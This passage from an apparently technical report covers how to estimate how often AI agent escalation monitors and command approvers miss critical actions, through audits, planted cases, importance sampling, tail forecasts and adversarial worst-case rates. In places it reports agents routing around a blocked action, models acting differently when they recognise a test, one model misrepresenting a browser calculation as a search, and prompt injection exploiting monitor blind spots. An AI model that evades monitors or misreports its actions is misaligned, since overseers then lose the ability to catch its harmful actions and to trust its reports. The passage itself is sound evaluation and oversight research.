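If all the misses are near the threshold, the stratified audit is better on both measures. If two are far from it, the stratified audit still finds a miss five times as often as the random audit, but it estimates the total number of misses less accurately. An audit meant to find examples that developers can learn from may therefore be a poor way to measure the miss rate.

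Auditing near the threshold makes sense if misses are mostly close calls. But a policy can also give a dangerous action a low risk score, for example because it treats a user's casual remark as permission. Auditors who rely on the same score will rarely check such actions. Score C from the risk–coverage section is an extreme case, because it puts ten critical decisions at the end of the queue. An audit of the decisions just below a 2% escalation threshold would never find any of them, even if repeated. The formula cannot correct for leaving them out, because decisions with no chance of selection have no valid weight.

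Finding no misses in the stratified audit is also weaker evidence than it looks. Only 200 of the audit's 1,000 reviews came from the 90,000 decisions far from the threshold, so up to about 1,350 misses could remain there. We could conclude only that Policy B catches at least 6.6% of critical decisions, compared with at least 24% if a random audit of the same size found no misses.

Auditors get the most precise estimate of the total when they sample each decision at a rate proportional to the square root of its chance of being a miss. In the middle row of the table, a decision near the threshold is about 17 times as likely to be a miss as one far from it, so auditors should sample it about four times as often. They would then audit about 260 decisions near the threshold and 740 elsewhere. The typical error would be 18 misses, compared with 22 for the random audit. The gain is modest, and auditors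 have to guess the relative chances in advance.

High weights also magnify labelling mistakes. If an auditor wrongly marks one harmless decision in the far stratum as critical, the estimate rises by 450 misses, so a second person should check every apparent miss. The log must also include decisions that never received a score, such as the file edits that bypassed the classifier in AmPermBench, and auditors would need to put them in a separate stratum.

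Auditors can also choose cases by their potential harm. Mansouri derives a rule for choosing which hidden outcomes to recover in order to narrow the range of possible tail losses. For each case, the rule multiplies the uncertainty about the outcome by how much the outcome would change the loss above a chosen cutoff, then divides by the cost of finding out. Under this rule, auditors would check a large payment before a file name, even if the policy had scored both as safe. In an experiment with loans whose repayments were known but masked, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity at a fixed cutoff. Recovering the same share at random removed 16%.

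The method assumes a limit on how much the odds of a bad outcome can differ between hidden and observed cases with the same recorded features. It also requires that every kind of case had some chance of being observed. A policy with a fixed threshold fails this requirement because nobody observes the cases below the threshold. Auditors can meet it by reviewing a small random sample of all cases, and can then use Mansouri's rule to choose more cases to review.

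### Auditing what reviewers approved

Sampling only unescalated decisions leaves out critical actions that a reviewer saw and wrongly approved. The standard legal protocol for including such errors comes from a court order in a price-fixing case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018). For a software-assisted review, it divides the collection into documents that reviewers marked relevant, documents that they marked irrelevant, and documents that the software excluded. The party randomly draws 500 documents from each of the first two groups and 2,000 from the third, then mixes them. An expert labels all 3,000 without knowing each document's group or any earlier label.

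To estimate recall, the party multiplies the share of relevant documents in each sample by the size of the group it was drawn from. It then divides the estimated number of relevant documents found by the estimated total in all three groups. Under the order, a recall of about 70 to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the importance and novelty of the missed documents also count.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* uses an invented example to show how much the middle group can matter. A review of 5 million documents appears to have a recall of 76% when the party samples only the discard pile. Sampling all three groups lowers the estimate to 37%, mainly because reviewers had wrongly marked 300,000 relevant documents as irrelevant. The article also quotes a real comparison by the law firm Redgrave, which found a recall of 100% from the discard pile alone and 64% from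 a blinded random sample of the whole collection. The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, but courts in two other large cases also rejected tests based only on the discard pile.

For an escalation policy, the matching groups are actions that reviewers stopped, actions that they approved, and decisions that never reached them. Suppose Policy B's reviewers approve 1,900 of the 2,000 escalations, including nine of the 95 critical ones. A random audit of 500 approvals would have a 94% chance of finding at least one of the nine, while an audit of 2,000 unescalated decisions would have only a 10% chance of finding any of the five misses. Reviewer errors are much easier to find because they are concentrated in a small group, so we can learn about their part of the end-to-end miss rate by auditing relatively few approvals.

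### When the checks were not random

Many organisations already have some labels for unescalated decisions, because staff look into things that seem odd. Doctors have similar data, since some patients with a normal result receive the definitive test anyway. Begg and Greenes proposed the usual correction for verification bias in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented study of 500 patients.

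| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found | Estimated disease in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan appears to detect 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. The correction applies each group's disease rate to everyone in the group, which lowers the estimate to about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%. This is inverse-probability weighting again, because each case in the normal group counts ten times and each case in the abnormal group counts 1.33 times.

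The correction is valid only if nothing but the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 normal patients because of their symptoms, disease was probably less common among the other 360, and the true detection rate was above 57%. The same error could make an escalation policy look far worse than it is. If engineers checked 1,000 suspicious-looking decisions and found four of Policy B's five misses, treating those checks as a random sample would give an estimate of 392 misses.

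*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers from selectively labeled data only under two conditions. Among cases with the same recorded information, whether a case has a label must be unrelated to its outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of being labeled. A planned random audit meets both conditions because the auditors set each case's chance of being checked, while checks that staff make on a hunch usually meet neither.

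Even a valid correction is unstable when misses are rare. In the scan example, finding one diseased patient in the normal group instead of two raises the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and reported a corrected detection rate of 100%. One missed case would have reduced the rate to 70%.

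In simulations of 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the definitive test, the results were about as precise as those from 100 fully tested patients. The usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. A log of 100,000 decisions may likewise contain very little information about misses.

### Comparing policies without knowing the total

An organisation can compare the recall of two policies without auditing the decisions that neither escalated. If it runs both policies on the same stream and reviews everything that either escalates, it knows how many critical decisions each one caught. Each policy's recall is that count divided by the total number of critical decisions in the stream. The total is unknown, but it is the same for both policies, so it cancels out in the ratio of their recalls. Policy B caught 95 critical decisions and Policy A caught 20, so B's recall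 is 4.75 times A's, whether the stream contains 100 critical decisions or 1,000. The ratio is enough to choose between the policies, but it doesn't show whether either is safe.

Comparisons over the whole range of thresholds need many more labels. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) studies how many are needed to prove which of two systems has the better AUGRC, whatever the unread labels turn out to be. Under the paper's assumptions, about half of the labels can be enough for a proof, but a method that must always be right has to read nearly all of them.

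Differences between human decision-makers can also provide labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes contraction, a method that uses the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. An organisation could apply this to teams with similar work but different escalation rates. If one team escalates 10% of its decisions, its reviewers' labels show which critical decisions within that 10% a policy with a 2% rate would have missed, but misses in the other 90% would remain hidden.

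### Anthropic's production sessions

The comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, mentioned earlier, shows how hard it is to interpret a sample that isn't random. Anthropic drew the sessions only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a fully reversible local change, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible company-wide harm.

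The earlier figures, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, are for unrequested harm at severity 7 or above. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested. The company doesn't report how many sessions there were, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals.

Both percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, 100 of them seriously harmful, and the systems flagged 50 of those in each mode. If they flagged 800 manual sessions and 2,100 auto-mode sessions in total, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Harmful sessions that the systems didn't flag could not enter the analysis. Adding a small random sample of all sessions from the same accounts, with the proper weights, would solve both problems for those accounts.

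Users chose their mode, so the manual group may also have included riskier work. Manual mode also doesn't guarantee that a person saw every action. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Some harm in the manual group may therefore have come from actions nobody reviewed, and Anthropic doesn't separate these from actions users approved. A fair comparison would assign modes at random, or at least compare similar tasks under similar rules.

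Errors by the grading model would matter most if they differed between modes. If the model wrongly marked 2% of harmless sessions as harmful in both groups and missed no real harm, the true shares would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, and auto mode would still look better. But if the model's input showed which mode a session used, or the model counted a user's approval of a prompt as a request, its errors could favour one mode. The Broiler Chicken protocol avoids the first problem by hiding each document's origin from the expert.

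Checking the grader against people also requires enough harmful examples. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a natural sample of 100 items with only two defects, where missing one defect changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A sample with 40 defects is much more informative, provided the evaluators reweight the results to match the real proportion of defects.

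### Incident reports and delayed outcomes

Some misses are found without an audit because they cause visible damage, as when a customer reports a missing payment or an engineer has to restore a deleted database. Confirmed incidents set a minimum on the number of misses, while a clean audit sets a likely maximum. If two of Policy B's five misses led to reports, it would have caught 95 of at least 97 critical decisions, so its recall could be at most 98%. Combined with a clean random audit of 1,000, these reports would put its recall between 24% and 98%.

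Reports can't be used to estimate the number of misses among unreviewed decisions because nobody knows the chance that a given miss will be reported. People usually notice a deleted database, but they may never discover that an agent copied a confidential file. Misses that happen to cause no harm produce no reports. The number of reports also depends on how easy reporting is and how hard people look for misses, so it may rise because detection improved rather than because the policy got worse.

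Recent decisions also look safer than old ones because their consequences have had less time to appear, so evaluators should compare policies after the same waiting period. Some outcomes appear outside the organisation's own records. Mansouri gives the example of a hospital that needs to know which patients had an adverse event within 30 days. If some later received care elsewhere, the hospital may have to link its records with those of other providers to learn their outcomes. An organisation could likewise check for reversed payments, restored backups or revoked passwords some weeks after the agent acted.

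Assuming a decision was safe because no problem appeared later repeats a known weakness of medical studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a scan for blood clots in the lungs, in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them received the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on seeing no signs of a clot during follow-up. Using a weaker check for negative results than for positive ones makes a test look better than it is, because the weaker check misses some cases of the disease.

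Evaluators can still combine reports with a random audit by counting each confirmed miss from a report once, removing those decisions from the log, and drawing the audit sample from the rest. They should not apply the audit's weights to reported misses, because those were not drawn at random. Evaluators can also use reports to check what risk scores the policy gave the missed decisions. If several scores were very low, the policy is rating some critical decisions as clearly safe, and auditors should shift more of their reviews to decisions far from the threshold.

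## Building and simulating rare cases

Audits of real decisions find few misses because few critical decisions occur. Evaluators can instead build critical cases, simulate far more decisions than an agent has made, or extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. Each provides more evidence than waiting for real cases would, but the result depends on how closely the artificial cases resemble real ones.

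### What carries over from an enriched test

A planted case is a critical case that evaluators insert on purpose, knowing in advance how a good policy should handle it. They can write one from scratch, adapt a past incident, or take a harmless task and change one file so that the usual command does damage. An enriched test set contains a larger share of critical cases than ordinary work does, whether evaluators planted them or collected them from records.

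Suppose evaluators test Policy B on 100 critical decisions and 100 ordinary ones, and it escalates the same share of each group as it did in the original 100,000 decisions. Precision in the table is the share of escalated decisions that are critical.

| Measure | Enriched test of 200 | Original 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 5% | 5% |
| Ordinary decisions escalated | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Escalation rate | 48.5% | 2% |
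| Residual miss rate | 4.9% | 0.005% |
| Precision | 98% | 4.75% |

The miss rate carries over because its total includes only critical decisions, so adding or removing ordinary ones can't change it. Precision depends on both groups:

precision = π*r* ÷ (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Here π is the share of decisions that are critical, *r* is the share of critical decisions that the policy escalates, and *f* is the share of ordinary ones that it escalates. Evaluators can measure *r* and *f* on the enriched test, then use the real value of π to predict precision in deployment.

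A test with 100 ordinary decisions is too small to estimate *f* precisely. If two of the 100 are falsely escalated, the 95% interval for *f* is 0.2–7%, or about 240 to 7,000 unnecessary reviews in the full stream. Ordinary decisions are easy to collect, so evaluators should include thousands of them.

The miss rate on planted cases is a good estimate of the real miss rate only if the planted cases resemble real ones. Suppose Policy B misses 1% of obvious dangers and 21% of subtle ones. If 80% of the planted cases are obvious, its measured miss rate is 5%. If only 30% of real critical decisions are obvious, its true miss rate is 15%. Evaluators who know the real mix can reweight the results, but evaluators often plant cases because they have seen too few real ones to know the mix. Anthropic's classifier had a miss rate about three times as high on real overeager actions as on synthetic data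 leaks.

### A balanced sample of frauds

Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested a language-model agent that investigates suspicious payments. The data came from PaySim, a simulation of 6.4 million mobile-money transactions, of which 0.13% are fraudulent. A conventional classifier scored each transaction, and the agent investigated some with uncertain scores, between 0.2 and 0.8. Fraud is rare among these too, with 184 cases out of 103,165 (0.18%) in a closely related set of uncertain transactions. Sharma therefore built a balanced sample of 30 frauds and 30 legitimate payments.

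The agent judged 39 of the 60 cases correctly (65.0%). Treating every payment with a score of 0.5 or more as fraud gave 43 correct answers (71.7%). The agent disagreed with the classifier on eight cases, each time clearing a payment that the classifier had flagged as fraudulent. Six of those payments were frauds and two were legitimate.

At the real fraud rate, the accuracy ranking would probably reverse, with the agent more accurate than the classifier. Among 100,000 uncertain transactions, the agent would miss about 36 more frauds but raise about 6,700 fewer false alarms. The false-alarm figure is very rough because it comes from two cases, but even the low end of its 95% interval is about 800. The 60-case test correctly shows that the agent misses more fraud, but its accuracy figures apply only if half of the uncertain transactions are fraudulent.

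Sharma also designed an escalation rule after studying the agent's mistakes. It sends a case to a person if the agent disagrees with the classifier and the classifier's score is either at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. On the same 60 cases, the rule escalated two, and the agent was wrong on both. Its precision was 100%, but it left 19 of the agent's 21 errors unescalated, a miss rate of 90% if every error counts as critical. The classifier made the same mistake as the agent in 15 of the 21, so no rule based on their disagreement could have caught more than six.

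Sharma calls the rule exploratory because it was fitted to the same cases used to test it. Its precision in deployment is almost unknown. The rule escalated none of the 30 legitimate payments, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 9.5%. At that rate, it would escalate about 9,500 legitimate payments and 12 frauds per 100,000 payments, for a precision of about 0.1%.

### Clues that a case is artificial

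Artificial cases can contain accidental clues to the right answer. In PaySim's simulated transactions, the change in the sender's balance matched the amount sent in 99.45% of frauds but only 21.3% of legitimate transactions. With the balance fields included, the classifier had an average precision of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Sharma suspected that the clue came from the simulator, and removing it reduced average precision to 0.768. Deleting only the calculated mismatch between the balance change and the amount was not enough, because the classifier could recalculate it from the two balances and the amount.

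An escalation policy could use similar clues. If every planted leak involves a file called "secrets" and no ordinary task does, a policy that escalates based on that name will have a low miss rate in the test and a much higher one in deployment.

The agent may also detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully, so it makes fewer critical decisions than it would in real work. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled almost 100% of cases from traditional, mostly synthetic evaluations as tests rather than real use, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Human reviewers can also recognize a test, so a planted prompt that looks out of place measures how well they do that.

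### Harmless twins

A policy may block a realistic dangerous case for the wrong reason. An approver that blocks every unfamiliar script, for example, will stop the useful ones as well as the dangerous ones. Evaluators can detect this by pairing each dangerous case with a harmless one that has the same request and command.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used twins to test CAPER, a system that approves or blocks a coding agent's shell commands, the typed instructions the agent gives a computer. The text of a command often doesn't reveal its effect. For example, "make clean" deletes whatever a project's build file lists, which could be temporary files in one project and source code in another.

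CAPER runs an agent's command before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model allows the command, CAPER keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

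The researchers used two benchmarks. The first has 682 tasks from SABER, in which a legitimate software request can lead to harm such as a leaked password or deleted data. The danger may come from instructions hidden in a file, a mistake by the agent or the state of the project. The second, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 dangerous tasks built from 13 small projects. In each, the user asks the agent to run a tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file the user didn't mention. Each dangerous task has a harmless twin, identical except that its tool does only what the user asked. The researchers ran every tool to confirm that the dangerous ones did damage and the harmless ones did not.

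| Approver | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Dangerous commands blocked | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a | n/a |
| Rule-based checker | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 62.7% | 2.0% |
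| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

(The last two columns are for YoloFS-Ext. Auto mode ran with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its results may not match those of the standard product.)

The approvers that read only text blocked dangerous commands and twins at almost the same rate, because the text didn't show the difference. Being stricter didn't help them tell the two apart. When CAPER's language model had the conversation and the command but no report of effects, harmful outcomes on YoloFS-Ext fell from 71.6% to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the twins, including 83.3% of those whose tool was a compiled program. It was mostly reacting to how the command looked, which testing on the dangerous tasks alone would not have shown.

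The researchers also had a model predict each command's effects from the files it could read. Harmful outcomes fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of twins. When given the observed effects, it blocked only one twin in 102.

The harmful-outcome rate can understate the miss rate, because an agent sometimes avoids the dangerous command without help. With CAPER inside Claude Code, the approver blocked the command in 64 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and seven tasks (about 7%) ended in harm. If none of those seven were among the 64, the approver missed seven of 71 dangerous commands, or about 10%. An approver can also make the agent less safe. The harmful-outcome rate was 94.1% with TS-Guard, compared with 71.6% with no approver. TS-Guard blocked 38.9% of commands on this benchmark but few of the dangerous ones, so it may have stopped the agent from inspecting the tools before running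 them.

The 1% of twins blocked also doesn't show how often CAPER would interrupt ordinary work, because it counts only the command that runs the tool. CAPER blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks, so it must have blocked something in at least five twins. On SABER it blocked 23.7% of all commands. Every SABER task contains a hazard, so the share should be lower in ordinary work, but the study did not measure it.

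CAPER's advantage is also largest on the benchmark that its developers built, where they hid the harm in the one place that other approvers don't check. Its lead on SABER is smaller but still clear, with 95% intervals of 5.0–9.1% for CAPER and 12.2–18.0% for auto mode. Wu and colleagues revised SABER's scoring after finding false positives, which lowered CAPER's rate from 9.0% to 6.7% and auto mode's from 16.0% to 14.8%. CAPER had the lowest rate under both versions. Each system ran each task once, and the 102 dangerous tasks share 13 projects, so they provide less independent evidence than 102 unrelated tasks would. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER.

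### Replaying real work

Evaluators can avoid most artificial clues by starting from real work. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has a new model write another. It then counts how often the new model misbehaves. Because the sample isn't enriched, these rates directly forecast how often each behaviour will occur after release. GPT-5.2 labelled the replayed conversations as tests 5.1% of the time, about as often as it did real ones.

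OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and compared its forecasts with the rates it later observed. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but the largest error for GPT-5.4 was an underestimate by a factor of 21. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the model used a browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search 35.2 times per 100,000 replies. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from changes in what users asked.

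The forecasts were best for behaviours whose rate changed substantially. Across all 20 behaviours, they did not significantly outperform the assumption that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. An organisation that only wants a rough rate for a stable behaviour may therefore gain little from the simulation.

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its commands could change real systems. OpenAI used 120,000 records of its employees' coding agents and had another language model simulate the tools. At first, a model used to distinguish the simulated runs from real ones failed only 11.6% of the time. Giving the tool simulator access to the project's files and past tool responses raised the failure rate to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Evaluators could run the same check on planted cases before using them.

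Replay doesn't make rare events more common, and OpenAI puts the rarest events it can detect at about one in 200,000 messages. Policy B's five misses per 100,000 decisions are frequent enough to appear in a large replay if someone labels the results, but a disaster that happens once in ten million decisions is too rare.

### Importance sampling

Suppose an event has probability *p* and evaluators simulate *n* independent runs. The standard error of the estimated probability, as a share of *p*, is about 1/√(*np*). Reducing it to 10% requires *np* = 100, or about 100 occurrences of the event. For a one-in-a-million event, that means 100 million runs.

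Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then correcting for the higher frequency. It suits tests of self-driving cars because engineers can simulate conditions that would take too long, or be too dangerous, to wait for on real roads. In a simplified, invented example, a simulated car follows another vehicle. In each run, the simulator sets how sharply the vehicle ahead brakes by drawing a number *z* from a standard normal distribution. The car crashes if *z* is at least 4.75, which happens about once in a million runs.

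The evaluator instead draws *z* from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, so about half of the runs end in a crash. Each crash then receives a weight, which is its probability density in ordinary traffic, *p*(*z*), divided by its density in the simulation, *q*(*z*):

*w*(*z*) = *p*(*z*) ÷ *q*(*z*) = exp(4.75²/2 − 4.75*z*)

A crash at *z* = 4.75 has a weight of about 0.000013. A crash at *z* = 5.5 requires much harder braking, which is rarer in real traffic, so its weight is 35 times smaller. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of runs. This estimate is correct on average for the same reason as the weighted audits described earlier. It reaches a standard error of 10% with about 540 runs, while plain sampling needs 100 million.

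The same method can test an escalation policy. Suppose a policy misses a critical decision only when a task involves a production system, an ambiguous instruction and a missing tool. If each condition holds in 1% of tasks, independently of the others, all three hold in one task in a million. Evaluators could build tasks in which each condition holds half the time, so that one in eight has all three. They would then weight each miss by (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008, and would need about 700 tasks for a 10% relative standard error.

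### Where the weights break down

Importance sampling works badly if the simulation rarely produces some of the failures that matter. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can lead to extremely large weights and unreliable estimates.

Suppose the simulated car also crashes when the vehicle ahead accelerates very sharply, at *z* below −4.75, because it follows that vehicle through a red light. The true crash rate is then two in a million. But a simulation centred on hard braking almost never produces hard acceleration, so its estimate stays near one in a million. The calculated standard error is still 10%, because the weights of the observed crashes don't reflect the missing ones. If an acceleration crash did occur in the simulation, its weight would be about 500 trillion and it would overwhelm every other result.

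The evaluator can fix this by centring half of the runs on each kind of crash, which again takes about 540 runs, but only if they know that both kinds exist. Planted tests have the same weakness, because evaluators can only plant dangers they have thought of.

A wrong model of ordinary conditions causes a different error. If braking varied 10% more in real traffic than in the simulator, the true rate of braking crashes would be nearly eight times the estimate, and more simulation would not reveal this. The escalation policy's weights are correct only if the three conditions occur independently. If production work is more likely than other work to come with ambiguous instructions, the real miss rate will be higher than the estimate.

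Weights also become unstable over long runs, because a run's weight is the product of its steps' weights. If each step independently raises the average squared weight by 10%, 100 steps raise it about 14,000-fold. Evaluators may therefore do better to change the starting task and then let the agent act normally.

### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined the general problem as estimating how often a model's output has a property that is too rare to find by random sampling. In their tests on small models, importance sampling over inputs outperformed extrapolation from the model's internal calculations, and both outperformed random sampling.

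Rare outputs can also come from a single input, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An escalation policy that uses a language model as its classifier could likewise catch a dangerous action in one test and miss it on a later attempt.

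To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse. They sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model. The estimates generally matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

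The researchers could check this only for probabilities large enough to show up in 10,000 plain samples, and they left out requests for which plain sampling found nothing. They also report an estimate as low as five in a trillion, which direct sampling could not confirm. To prevent infinite weights, they blended the two models' predictions for each token (a word or part of a word), but the weights can still be large. With an equal blend, each token can double the weight, so a 100-token answer could in theory have a weight of 2¹⁰⁰. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an organisation that rents a model usually doesn't have.

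Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, and some rewrites changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. An estimate that is accurate for one planted case may therefore be wrong for another that a person would consider equivalent.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Another method has evaluators measure how close each run came to a failure, so they don't need to know where the failures are. In the driving case, they could record the smallest gap between the two vehicles. They run the simulator, keep the 10% of runs with the smallest gaps, and make small random changes to those to produce new runs that are at least as dangerous. They keep the most dangerous 10% of the new runs and repeat. If each stage keeps one run in ten, six stages reach a one-in-a-million event.

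If the runs were independent, 5,400 per stage (32,400 in total) would give a standard error of about 10%. In practice, runs within a stage resemble each other, so more are needed. The method can also fail if crashes give no warning. For example, if a sensor fault causes a crash from a safe distance, keeping the runs with the smallest gaps leads the search away from that crash.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied this method to models they could only prompt, in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They estimated how often a prompt caused an extremely long or repetitive answer, sometimes with as few as 200 prompts. They generated the prompts as strings of tokens from random numbers instead of using requests from users, and they warn that the probabilities are controlled comparisons, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. An organisation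 could use such figures to compare two agents on the same artificial inputs, but not to calculate a miss rate.

*SCARCE* (2026) aims closer to real use by estimating how often a model breaks a safety policy across a population of users, a stated share of whom are adversarial. The estimate depends on that share, which the evaluator has to choose. The paper also points out that when the same runs are used to set each stage's threshold and estimate its probability, an unlucky early sample affects every later stage.

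### Extrapolating to a larger deployment

Simulation still needs a model of what agents will encounter. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a small sample of queries to forecast what would happen with many more from the same source. The method uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A test with no bad answers can still be informative, because some queries may have been more likely than others to produce one.

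The highest elicitation probability in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows. To forecast how fast, the researchers converted each probability *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

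Here *S*(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ. The researchers fitted *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in *n* exceeds is then −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. (The paper prints *b* with the wrong sign in this last step.)

For example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries finds that the most dangerous 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous 0.1% at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the straight-line rule, it shrinks by a third of its current size with every further tenfold increase in queries.

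| Number of queries | Likely highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the second measurement had been one in 5,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be one in 25 instead of one in 60. Using ten scores instead of two makes the line steadier, but it still depends on a few queries.

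The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They compared it with a simpler forecast that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Error, straight-line method | Error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
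| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these errors must have involved very small probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points. In a safety test, underestimating the risk is usually more harmful than overestimating it, and the straight-line method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

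In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence because they could calculate it without repeated sampling. These figures understate the real risk because a model can phrase the same information in many other ways. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, then predicted the worst case among unseen queries. Their test was much easier because they predicted the worst case among about 5,400 queries from 2,300, and they split the data at random, so rewrites of the same request could appear in both groups.

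For an escalation policy, the matching quantity is the chance that it misses a given critical case on any one run. Suppose the policy catches all of 300 planted cases on the first attempt. Repeated runs might show that it misses a few of them one time in 50, and evaluators could extrapolate from those miss rates to a larger number of cases. If the policy gives the same answer every time, they could instead extrapolate from its risk scores to forecast how often a critical decision will score below the escalation threshold.

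The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source and that users don't change their behaviour in response to the model. Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test, so forecasts for billions of queries rely on the line staying straight well beyond that range. The method also assumes that the worst cases belong to the same tail as the others. If a policy never checks one route, such as direct file edits, the scores of the cases it does check contain no information about how many critical decisions will take that route.

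## Failures chosen by an adversary

A miss rate measured on one mix of cases may not hold for another, and an attacker can change the mix. The usual attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or code file that the agent will read. If the attacker finds a kind of dangerous action that the policy rarely escalates, most later critical decisions may be of that kind.

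An agent can also change the mix of actions that go ahead. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task, which goes ahead only if it gets past the classifier.

### The worst-case miss rate

Let *m*(*x*) be the chance that a policy misses the critical case *x*. The ordinary miss rate averages *m*(*x*) over the cases in the test. The worst-case miss rate is its highest value over *X*, the set of cases that the adversary can produce:

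worst-case miss rate = max *m*(*x*), for *x* in *X*

Suppose Policy B always misses the same five of 100 critical decisions, while Policy G has a random 5% chance of missing each one. Both have a miss rate of 5%. But an attacker who learns what Policy B's five misses have in common can repeat them, so the worst-case rate is 100% for Policy B and 5% for Policy G. The worst-case rate also depends on *X*, which is larger for an attacker who knows the classifier's instructions than for one who can only edit a web page.

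Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, gives only a lower bound on the worst-case rate. If testers find an attack that gets through 30% of the time, the worst-case rate is at least 30%. A successful attack may still exist even if they find none.

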